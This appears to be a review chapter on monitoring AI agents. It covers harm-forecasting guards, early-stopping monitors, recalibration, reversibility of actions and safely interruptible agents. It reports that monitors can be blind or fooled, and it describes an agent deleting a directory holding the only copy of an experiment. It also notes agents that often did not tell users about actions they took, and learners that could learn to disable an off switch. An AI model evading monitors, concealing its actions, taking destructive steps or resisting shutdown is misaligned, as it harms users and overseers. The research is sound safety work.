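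The results on the household tasks were less favorable. With enforced predictions, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and changed little for the other two models. Small differences on these tasks mean very little, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when predictions were optional, even though it never asked for one.

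With enforcement, digital tasks used about 850,000 tokens on average, 6.3 times as many as without predictions, and household tasks used 3.2 times as many. Each check sends the history and the policies to the second model again, and every blocked action requires a new proposal and another check.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the current action or a later one would break a rule, looking up to five actions ahead on digital tasks. Accuracy was often fairly high while recall, the share of real violations that the models predicted, was low. This can happen when violations are rare. If 10% of actions break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 90% accurate but has zero recall. Several models' recall also dropped sharply for actions after the current one.

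### What the altered predictions show

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the forecasts' contents by altering the forecasts in the enforced setting. Every forecast includes a verdict, which determines whether the action goes ahead, and most also include an explanation and advice for the agent.

Three of the alterations removed the advice but kept the verdict. One of these also removed the explanation, another replaced it with irrelevant text, and the third replaced it with filler of about the same length. A fourth alteration only garbled key words in the explanation. These controls test whether the agent needs to know why its action was blocked. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanations apparently helped Qwen find another way to do the task, but they weren't what kept it safe. Gemini, by contrast,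 became less safe and completed less when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled.

All four controls kept the genuine verdict, which is the most important part of the prediction, so they don't show that safety improves even when predictions are worthless.

Another change reversed the verdict as well, so the guard blocked actions it classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. The last control replaced the prediction with a sandbox, where a program carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules.

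| Feedback to the agent | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed predictions gave the highest safety scores and almost no completed work. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the reversed guard blocked most of what the agents tried, which also kept them from breaking rules. A safety score therefore can't be interpreted without the completion score. The result doesn't show that normal predictions improve safety in the same way, because agents using those still finished most of their tasks. A better test would block actions at random, as often as the normal guard does, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include this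 control. If random blocking improved safety just as much, the predictions would be adding nothing.

The sandbox tests whether better information about the next step would help. For Qwen and GLM, it made almost no difference to safety, which suggests that their remaining violations didn't come from misjudging immediate effects. For Gemini, it raised safety by 10 points over normal predictions without reducing completion, so poor predictions seem to have been the problem there. Even a perfect check of one action can't rule out a violation several steps later.

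One household run shows how a correct forecast can still fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the second model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

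### Grading a forecast against one recorded ending

Zhao and colleagues graded each forecast against what happened next in the recorded run. The record contains only one of the many ways the run could have continued.

Suppose that 100 unfinished runs each have a 30% chance of ending in harm, and 30 of them do. A forecaster that gives each run a 30% risk is exactly right. But if it has to answer yes or no, its most accurate answer is "no" every time, which misses all 30 harmful runs and gives a recall of zero. Answering "yes" every time would give perfect recall, but 70 of the 100 alarms would be false.

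The problem gets worse the further ahead the forecaster has to predict. One step ahead, a good forecaster may be able to separate runs with a 95% risk from runs with a 1% risk. Five steps ahead, the best possible forecast may be 20% for all of them, because the agent has yet to make the choices that will separate them. Recall would then fall even if the forecaster made no mistakes. The drop that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore reflect weaknesses in the models, unavoidable uncertainty, or both.

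Their scoring also requires the exact step. If a model predicts that the agent will publish private data on the third action, but the agent does so on the fourth, the model gets one false alarm and one miss. Yet this forecast would have been nearly perfect for a guard deciding whether to intervene now. It would make more sense to ask whether a violation will occur within the next few actions.

Asking for probabilities solves much of the problem. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. For the 100 runs, a forecast of 30% has an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.70 for a forecast of 100%. The forecast that matches the actual rate of harm has the lowest error, even though each run has only one recorded ending. As with rollout labels, the luck in individual endings averages out over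 many runs.

A more direct way to check a forecast is to restore a saved prefix of a run, let the agent continue from it ten or twenty times, and compare the forecast with the share of continuations that end in harm. StreamGuard gets its training targets for text by sampling continuations in this way. Doing this for agents requires an environment that a program can reset, and several times as much computation for every run.

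### Forecasts based on agents without a monitor

ProbGuard learns from runs recorded before deployment, when nobody was intervening. In the file-sharing example, its estimate of 0.6 after the move means that 40% of such runs would leak the file if the monitor did nothing. This estimate is the right one for deciding whether to intervene, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction of what the agent and the monitor will do together, as with the token filter of Einbinder and colleagues.

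The number also becomes outdated as soon as the monitor acts. Suppose the agent reads a warning and decides not to share the file. The file is still in the folder, so the symbolic state hasn't changed and the chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is still 0.6. As a result, the monitor may warn the agent again at every step. Recording whether the agent has received a warning would fix this, but then the chain needs training runs in which agents received warnings.

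Retraining a monitor on monitored runs can make it worse. If the monitor halts every run in which a confidential file reaches the folder, the new logs will contain no leaks from that state. If halted runs are then counted as safe, the retrained monitor will treat moving the file as harmless and stop intervening. Leaving the halted runs out leaves no data on what happens after the file is moved. Developers could instead continue halted runs in a sandbox to see how they would have ended, or keep using the original unmonitored runs as long as the agent stays the same.

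A forecast can change the behavior it describes if the agent can read it. In several of the runs Zhao and colleagues examined, an agent prepared an action, received a forecast of zero risk, and treated the forecast as confirmation. One of these agents filed a compliance report after the second model found no violations, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of the access rules. Without a forecast, the same agents could often identify risks themselves. A monitor that warns the agent of dangers and otherwise stays silent would at least avoid this false reassurance.

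## Ending agent runs that are predicted to fail

Agents often keep working long after a run has gone wrong, and the developer pays for every step. A monitor can save some of that money by ending runs that will probably fail, but a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. This kind of monitor predicts whether the agent will complete its task, whereas the guards in the previous section predict harm.

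Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple test of whether such a monitor pays for itself. Let $g$ be the share of the agents' total cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the monitor's own cost as a share of the same total, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the monitor ends. The monitor then multiplies the cost per successful run by

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

This is below 1 only if $g > m + r$. Skipping 10% of tasks at random would save 10% of the cost and lose 10% of the successes, so a monitor has to do better than that.

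### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a run after every step, and a run that will succeed has a 2% chance of crossing the alarm threshold at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks is $1-0.98^{30}$, or 45%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a false alarm rate of 0.17% per check.

As with streaming guards, false alarms at neighboring checks tend to coincide. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. By the same reasoning, 30 checks that each stop 2% of successful runs could together stop anywhere from 2% to 60% of them.

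Setting the threshold using whole runs is therefore safer. Developers can take successful runs, record the worst score each one reached at any check, and choose a threshold that only 5% of these scores cross, as StopLoss does. This method accounts for the number of checks and how much they overlap, but only if future runs resemble the recorded ones.

### How E-valuator accumulates evidence

A threshold on the worst score reacts to one bad moment and ignores the rest of the run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, instead combine all the scores so far. They start with a verifier, which can be any model that scores each action, and compare how likely the sequence of scores $S_1,\dots,S_t$ is in failing and in successful runs:

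$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

Suppose each score is either good or bad, independently of the others, and that 60% of scores are bad in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. A bad score then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a good score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The ratio starts at 1, so three bad scores bring it to 27, which is past 20. If the third score is good and the rest are bad, the ratio goes 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5, 40.5 and takes five steps to pass 20.

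In a successful run, the next score multiplies the ratio by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. If the gambler quits on reaching $20, their average money is still at most $1, so they can reach $20 at most one time in 20. Stopping runs when the ratio reaches 20 therefore ends at most 5% of successful runs, however many checks there are. In general, stopping at a ratio of $1/\alpha$ ends at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. Among all statistics with this kind of guarantee, the ratio grows fastest in failing runs, measured by its average logarithm.

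Nobody knows the true probabilities of the score sequences, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from finished runs:

1. Collect runs with their verifier scores and outcomes, and split them into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a small classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores so far.
3. Divide the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure. The result is an estimate of $M_t$.
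4. On the second half, record the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and set the threshold from these, with a margin for the limited sample.
5. In a new run, update the ratio after every action and stop if it exceeds the threshold.

The third step matters because an accurate probability of success is not enough to limit false alarms. In one of their examples, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. Ending every run with a chance below 1% would end about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the two groups contain about the same number of successes.

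The fourth step uses a calibrated threshold instead of the bound of $1/\alpha$, which holds only for exact ratios. When Sadhuka and colleagues used a randomized version of that bound with estimated ratios, it allowed too many false alarms on four of six datasets. The calibrated threshold requires that new runs come from the same mix of tasks, the same agent and the same verifier as the calibration runs. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit on false alarms also needs at least 116 successful runs in the second half alone, and with fewer the program never stops any run. The limit applies to the average over all successful runs, so one difficult kind of task could account for most of the false alarms.

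The six datasets covered mathematics and question answering. The agents were two tool-using systems and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned in steps. For Claude, the verifier was the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd*. E-valuator kept false alarms below the chosen limit on every dataset. Here are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs ended | Failing runs ended |
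|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomized $1/\alpha$ bound | 41% | 84% |
| Worst verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two rows have quite different false alarm rates, so they don't show clearly how much the accumulated ratio helps. A limit of 40% would also be far too loose for most uses.

The savings were small. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the right answers while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the right answers, so the number of tokens per right answer fell by only about 2%. In the best case that Sadhuka and colleagues mention, 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, it fell by 11%. The savings were small probably because the verifiers were weak. A threshold can't add information that the scores lack, and the verifiers'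 AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Reading the agent's activations

Ruan and colleagues found a stronger signal in the model's internal activations. After each of an agent's first six rounds of interaction, a linear probe uses these activations to estimate whether the run will fail. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated store, with 800 runs for each model in each environment. On TextCraft, the probes for two of the models already had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round.

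Each round has its own threshold. A program tries 46,656 combinations of strictness for the six rounds and picks the one that saves the most while keeping a chosen share of successful runs. The table shows the share of generated tokens it saved on test tasks:

| Task and agent | Target: keep 90% of successes | Keep 95% | Keep 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 32% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 27% | 15% |
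| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 42% | 26% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 14% | 12% |

With a 95% target, the number of tokens used per success falls by 9% to 42%, not counting the overhead of monitoring, which Ruan and colleagues didn't measure. Spreading the checks over several rounds helped a great deal. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the best single check saved only 8% at the 90% target, because the probe was near chance in the first round and became accurate by the third.

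The same procedure worked less well with observable features such as response length, token probabilities and error messages. With a 95% target, these features saved 10% for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while the probe saved 42%. But the features were deliberately simple, so a monitor that reads the text of the run might come closer to the probe's savings.

### Reading the last few steps

StopLoss works with models whose activations nobody outside the company can read. It is a set of five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models that read an agent's last three actions and observations. They check at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and the run ends if their average failure score crosses a threshold. Liang and colleagues trained them on 61,315 such excerpts, labeling every excerpt from a failed run as a reason to abort. They then tested the monitor on coding agents that used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet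 4.6, with a target of losing at most 5% of successes:

| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs ended | Failing runs ended | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

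With Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor ended 40 runs that would have succeeded and fewer that would have failed. It ended a third of all runs but avoided about 45% of the cost, so it mostly ended expensive runs, including expensive successes. The cost per solved task still fell by a quarter, but a developer who needs those 40 issues fixed would not regard this as a saving.

With the same threshold, the monitor ended 1.0% of successful Luna runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, although it ranked runs about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs, which get more checks, may be part of the reason. But the median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, a difference of one check, so most of the extra false alarms probably came from higher failure scores on the Pro tasks.

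The few correct stops on Verified came early. In a larger set of Luna runs that included these, the monitor correctly stopped eight failing runs, typically with 64.5% of the run's cost not yet spent. But three of the eight accounted for two-thirds of the savings.

Larger models judged the runs better in some cases but still cost more than they saved. Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.75 on the Sonnet runs from Verified, compared with 0.56 for StopLoss. It avoided 16% of the agents' cost, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, so the cost per solved task rose by a third.

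### Doomed only for this agent

All these monitors learn from runs that particular agents finished with particular tools and a step limit. They therefore make the own-continuation assumption, and "doomed" means only that this kind of agent will probably fail under these conditions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Whether a given mistake is fatal can depend on the environment. Software agents often recovered without noticing the mistake, because the environment's feedback caught it. Agents operating a computer tended to notice their errors but, without such feedback, stayed stuck.

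Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on its budget. *Doomed from the Start* limits runs to 10 or 20 rounds, so a run that needed 25 counts as a failure. *BAGEN* (2026) has agents forecast whether they can finish within a budget. Stopping runs when the agent answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failing runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of the stopped runs might have succeeded with a larger budget.

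If a run is likely to fail because the agent is too weak, a stronger one can step in. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let a cheap model work on a software issue for three turns, then predict whether it will succeed. If success seems unlikely, a stronger model starts over from the original issue without seeing the cheap model's reasoning, which can bias it toward the same mistakes. At some thresholds for switching, the combination solved slightly more issues than the strong model alone, since each model can solve some issues that the other can't. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) similarly has a weak agent quit early and ask a stronger one for help.

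Even the same model can rescue some of these tasks. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, end suspicious coding runs and start fresh ones with the same model. The new run doesn't see the old reasoning, but it can inspect the old code changes and apply or discard them. They tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, using a threshold meant to end 25% of successful runs:

| After an alarm | Stopped failures now solved | Stopped successes lost | All tasks solved |
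|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | | 66.6% |
| Start again from nothing | 20.2% | 27.5% | 66.8% |
| Start again with the old changes on offer | 28.9% | 8.8% | 71.8% |

A fifth of the correctly predicted failures became successes on a second attempt without any help, so some of these failures were due to bad luck in one run. Offering the second attempt the changes from the first run mainly protected runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. This took 44% more tokens than running each task once, partly because the first run was allowed to continue after the alarm until its edits were complete, which also helped.

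A hint is cheaper than a restart, but it can derail a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, either warned an agent about likely failure or undid its last action and let it try again. If a share $p$ of runs would fail, intervention rescues a share $r$ of those, and it breaks a share $d$ of the others, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

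Their failure predictor had an AUC of 0.94, yet interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to 38.5% or less. Interventions helped Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, because it already failed about nine times out of ten and had few successes to lose. A pilot there gave $p$ = 89%, $r$ = 12% and $d$ = 56%, from which the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

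When an agent can make several attempts and keep the best one, it can also make sense to end a run that isn't going to fail, because the run may be unlikely to beat the best result so far. In *GainCtrl*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) predict how much continuing is likely to improve on that result. Suppose an earlier attempt scored 0.8 and the current one will end at 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability. The expected gain is 0.1, because a score of 0.6 would waste tokens but leave the best result at 0.8. The prediction still assumes that the same agent continues, and Zhao and colleagues train a separate predictor for every combination of agent and environment.

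### Recalibrating after the agent changes

A new version of an agent may succeed where the old one got stuck. Suppose 5% of runs with a certain pattern of errors used to succeed and now 50% do. A monitor with the old threshold will keep ending those runs, and half of its alarms on that pattern will be false.

A monitor doesn't always need retraining to work on a new model. Wang and colleagues trained one on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and applied it to three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, adjusting only the thresholds. With a target of ending 5% of successful runs, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across the four models. StopLoss, trained only on runs by GPT models, transferred less well. At step 8 on Verified, its AUC was 0.63 for Luna and 0.58 for Sonnet. Changing the threshold doesn't improve how well a monitor ranks runs, and with its Sonnet threshold StopLoss stopped none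 of Sonnet's runs on Verified. Probes are the most closely tied to one model, because they use its activations. Ruan and colleagues advise refreshing the probe, the thresholds and the overall guarantee after any such shift.

Recalibrating the monitor requires finished runs by the new agent, and a stricter guarantee requires more of them. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor lets at least 95% of successful runs finish, a developer needs at least 59 successes. Showing the same for 99% of successful runs takes at least 299. These minimums apply only if the monitor would have ended none of the successful runs in the sample. If the agent succeeds half the time, 299 successes take about 600 runs, during which the monitor can record its alarms but must not act on them.

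### Stopped runs have no recorded ending

The experiments with E-valuator, the probes and StopLoss all used recordings of complete runs and calculated what would have happened if a monitor had ended the runs early, so the researchers know which successful runs would have been lost. Once a monitor actually ends runs, the developer can't tell whether a given alarm was false.

Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes training only on the accepted cases as a naive solution. For agents, training only on uninterrupted runs provides no data on what happens after an alarm, the same gap described earlier for monitors that forecast harm. Counting every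 stopped run as a failure is worse, because each false alarm is then counted as correct.

Reweighting the surviving runs can correct the bias if the data contains everything that influenced both the decision to end a run and the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this fails when some of the reasons are unobserved, as when an operator cancels runs on a hunch and doesn't write down why. An automatic monitor can log its reasons, but if it cancels every run above a threshold, there are no finished runs above that threshold to reweight.

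The remedy is to let a random share of the flagged runs continue. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 runs and a random draw lets 10 of them finish. If 2 of the 10 succeed, about 20 of the 100 flagged runs would have succeeded. If 600 unflagged runs also succeed, the monitor is flagging about 20 of the 620 runs that would succeed if allowed to finish, or 3%. In retraining, each of the 10 finished runs counts ten times, to represent the flagged runs that were stopped. The draw should happen at the first alarm and apply to the rest of the run, since a later alarm would otherwise stop the run before the developer sees how it ends.

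Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because the standard error on that 20% is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 4 points takes 100 finished runs, or 1,000 alarms if one in ten flagged runs is still allowed to continue. A developer could let more runs continue just after an update, when the old threshold is least reliable, and fewer later.

Letting flagged runs continue is reasonable only where the worst result is wasted computation, as in a sandbox. A low predicted chance of failure doesn't make a run safe. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so a monitor trained on such scores would learn to let similar runs continue.

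## Matching the assumption to the safety decision

Stopping a coding agent too early wastes some computation, but letting an agent delete the wrong directory can destroy work that nobody can recover. The right assumption about the rest of a run therefore depends on the decision at hand. Three questions narrow it down:

1. Who will act after the decision?
2. Can anyone undo the next step?
3. Will anyone be able to intervene later?

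The first question determines whose continuations to consider. An agent that carries on alone will probably do what it did in similar runs, so its own continuations are the natural forecast. The best case is more accurate if a program will search for the best next step at every turn, and the worst case may be more accurate if an attacker can influence the remaining steps. The other two questions determine how much harm a wrong forecast does. In the disk cleanup episode, an error hardly matters while the agent is comparing old files, because that changes nothing and the user can still step in afterward. An error matters much more when the agent is about to delete the files without a backup, because the deletion can't be undone.

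### What it costs to allow one action

Suppose an agent asks to run a command, and a monitor estimates a 0.002 chance that it would cause harm. Harm would be a loss of 1,000, and stopping the agent needlessly would be a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 for allowing the command and 0.998 × 5, or about 5, for stopping it. Allowing the command therefore minimizes the expected loss, but stopping it minimizes the worst-case loss, which is 5 instead of 1,000.

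More generally, if harm costs $C$, a needless stop costs $K$ and the chance of harm is $p$, allowing the action is better on average when

$$p < \frac{K}{C+K}$$

Here the limit is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, which is only 2.5 times the forecast. If the monitor has underestimated the risk by a factor of five, the true chance is 1%, the expected loss from allowing the command is 10, and stopping is better. An error that large is quite possible. If the forecast of 0.002 comes from one harmful use in 500, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

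A later check can matter more than a better forecast:

| Decision | Expected loss if the chance of harm is 0.002 | If it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 5 | 5 |
| Allow, with no later check | 2 | 10 |
| Allow, and a later check prevents 95% of harms | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Allow, and a later check prevents 50% of harms | 1 | 5 |
| Allow, but the check comes after irreversible harm | 2 | 10 |

If a later check prevents 95% of harms, stopping now is the better choice only when the chance of harm exceeds 9%. That is 45 times the forecast, so a fivefold error in the forecast no longer changes the decision. False alarms from the check add another 0.1 to the loss if it stops 2% of harmless runs. But if this command does the irreversible damage itself, a later check comes too late to prevent it, and the decision again depends on whether the forecast is right.

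The 95% also has to apply to the harms that the first monitor underestimates. If the same language model does both jobs, it may well miss the same harms twice. The table's 50% row shows that waiting is then no better than stopping at a 1% chance of harm.

The main objection to using the worst case is that the answer doesn't depend on the probability. It is the same for a risk of 0.002, 0.2 or one in a billion. Over 1,000 commands like this one, the expected loss would be about 5,000 from stopping every time, compared with 2,000 from allowing them all. The larger loss may be justified if an attacker can choose when the harmful ending happens, because a frequency from ordinary use is then no guide. Otherwise, it is better to be cautious by using the highest probability consistent with the evidence. At 1.1%, the expected loss from allowing the command is 11 without a later check and about 0.6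 with a good one, compared with about 5 from stopping it, so the cautious answer is to stop it in the first case and allow it in the second.

The worst-case comparison should also cover both options. The loss of 5 from stopping is only an assumption in this example. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping could also cause a loss of 1,000, and then comparing worst cases no longer gives a reason to prefer either option.

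### When a step counts as undoable

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state. Whoever took the action must be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. A log of every edit can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

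Even exact restoration can do damage if other people have kept working. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. A merge kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph and deferred the decision when the changes overlapped. Similarly, deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look as it did before, but also removed a row someone else had since added.

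The paper sorts tool calls into five classes, from calls that only read data to those that disclose information or can't be classified. Its registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 are in the least reversible class. But these labels are uncertain. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with 75, and rated 67 as harder to undo than the registry did. If that review is more accurate, a monitor that relied on the registry would often overestimate how easily a call can be undone.

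Whether a call is reversible can also depend on the prefix. Fetching a web page is harmless at the start of a run, but after the agent has read private data, the request could leak that data. The paper's guard therefore treats such a request as irreversible unless its destination is on an approved list.

*POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It works out a specific sequence of recovery steps and shows the steps to a person before they approve an action. This seems more useful than a label alone, because the person can see whether recovery needs a backup or a permission that doesn't exist.

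Recovery also requires someone to notice the mistake, so a user who doesn't know about a mistaken cancellation can't reverse it, even when an undo button is available. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents acted more often when the action was reversible. The rate rose by 21 to 44 percentage points for four of 13 agents in one condition, and by 29 to 38 points for three agents in another. In a third condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

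### Five decisions

The three questions lead to different assumptions for different decisions:

| Decision | Who acts next | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an action | The agent, and any later check | The agent's usual continuation, with the check included, unless an attacker could steer an irreversible step |
| Pause for a human | A person | The agent's usual continuation if nobody pauses it, compared with what the person would catch |
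| Stop a run | Nobody, or a new run | The agent's usual continuation without a monitor, compared with the state that stopping leaves behind |
| Hand over to a backup | The backup controller | The backup's best actions against the worst plausible disturbances |
| Choose between plans | Whoever carries out the plan | The best choices that party will really make, averaged over chance events |

Pausing to ask a person about the command is often a good compromise. Suppose that asking adds a loss of 0.5 and the person catches 90% of harms without blocking anything harmless. The expected loss is then 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.7, which is lower than the expected loss from allowing the command or stopping the run. Pausing has the lowest expected loss of the three options when the chance of harm is between about 0.06% and 4.3%, so it is still the best choice if the true chance is five times the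 forecast of 0.2%. However, if the person catches fewer than a quarter of harms, pausing at the original forecast has a higher expected loss than allowing the command.

People may well become that careless if a monitor requests approval too often. *Can You Undo It?* replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted how often different rules would have required approval. A rule covering every change to data would have required it 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run. The guard that also watches for leaks would have required it nine more times. In the 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible, the guard would have paused the agent before that action every time, while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks. The replay shows where a guard would have paused the agent, but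 not whether people would have made the right decision.

To decide whether to stop a run, a developer needs to forecast what the agent would do unmonitored, as with the harm monitors discussed earlier. The developer also needs to know what stopping would leave behind, such as an unfinished update, a locked file or a customer who has paid but received nothing.

A handover decision depends mainly on whether the backup could still recover after one more step by the agent, which is what the safety value in a safety filter measures. Backups can fail too, so the agent's own likely behavior still matters a little. Suppose the backup fails 1% of the time if it takes over now, but 10% of the time if the agent takes one more step and then needs a rescue. Waiting is safer as long as the chance of needing a rescue is below 10%. This calculation needs an own-continuation forecast for the agent and a separate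 estimate for the backup, and a single score for the prefix can't replace both.

In the opening example with plans A, B and C, A is best if a capable planner controls the endings, B if the current policy does and C if an attacker does. Reversibility can change this ranking. Suppose we can see which ending is coming under A while there is still time to switch to C, but B allows no switch. Switching replaces A's −20 ending with a 2, which raises A's average to 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.0, slightly above B's 4.9. If B allows the same switch, its average rises to 5.6 and B is best again. The comparison therefore has to include any later intervention for every plan it could apply to.

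### A walk along a cliff

A standard textbook example in reinforcement learning shows how much it matters who acts next. An agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff along the direct route. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. While learning, the agent moves at random 10% of the time to keep trying new things.

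Two learning methods give different results. *Q-learning* adjusts its score for action $a$ in state $s$ toward

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. It assumes that the agent will take the best action from then on. *Sarsa* adjusts its score toward

$$r + Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next, including the random ones.

Q-learning learns to walk along the cliff edge because that is the shortest route for an agent that never slips. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the cliff. Q-learning collects less reward during training because the agent does slip. It moves at random 10% of the time, and one in four random moves from the edge goes over it, so each step there has a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten squares, the chance of a fall is 22%, while the detour lowers the reward by only a few points.

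On this grid, Q-learning has found the best route for an agent that has stopped exploring, while Sarsa has found a good one for an agent that still explores. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, both methods end up on the short route. A developer who will switch off exploration before deployment can use Q-learning's scores, as long as any falls during training happen in a simulator.

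One objection to best-case scores is that real agents keep making mistakes after training. Q-learning can account for these mistakes if they are modeled as part of the environment. If gusts of wind caused the slips, Q-learning would average over them and stay away from the edge, because its maximum covers only the agent's own choices. It walks along the edge because the slips are the agent's own random moves, which it treats as choices the agent could have made better. If a language model misreads one instruction in fifty and will keep doing so, treating the misreadings as chance events is safer than treating them as choices.

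### Learners that plan around interruptions

The same difference affects whether an agent learns to avoid human oversight. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Its designers want it to prefer the outside work. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors. An agent that reasons this way could also learn to disable its off switch.

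Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior instead of an event in its environment. Q-learning then ignores interruptions, because it updates its scores using the best next action, whatever the agent was forced to do. Sarsa adapts to them, because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its scores with an action drawn from its own policy in place of the one the operator imposed.

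The proof requires that the agent isn't interrupted every time during learning. If someone always stops it in a certain situation, it never finds out what would have happened next. For the same reason, a monitor that ends every suspicious run can't learn how those runs would have continued.

Langlois and Everitt tested four learners on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it has trouble reaching its goal.

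| Learner | Next action it assumes | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
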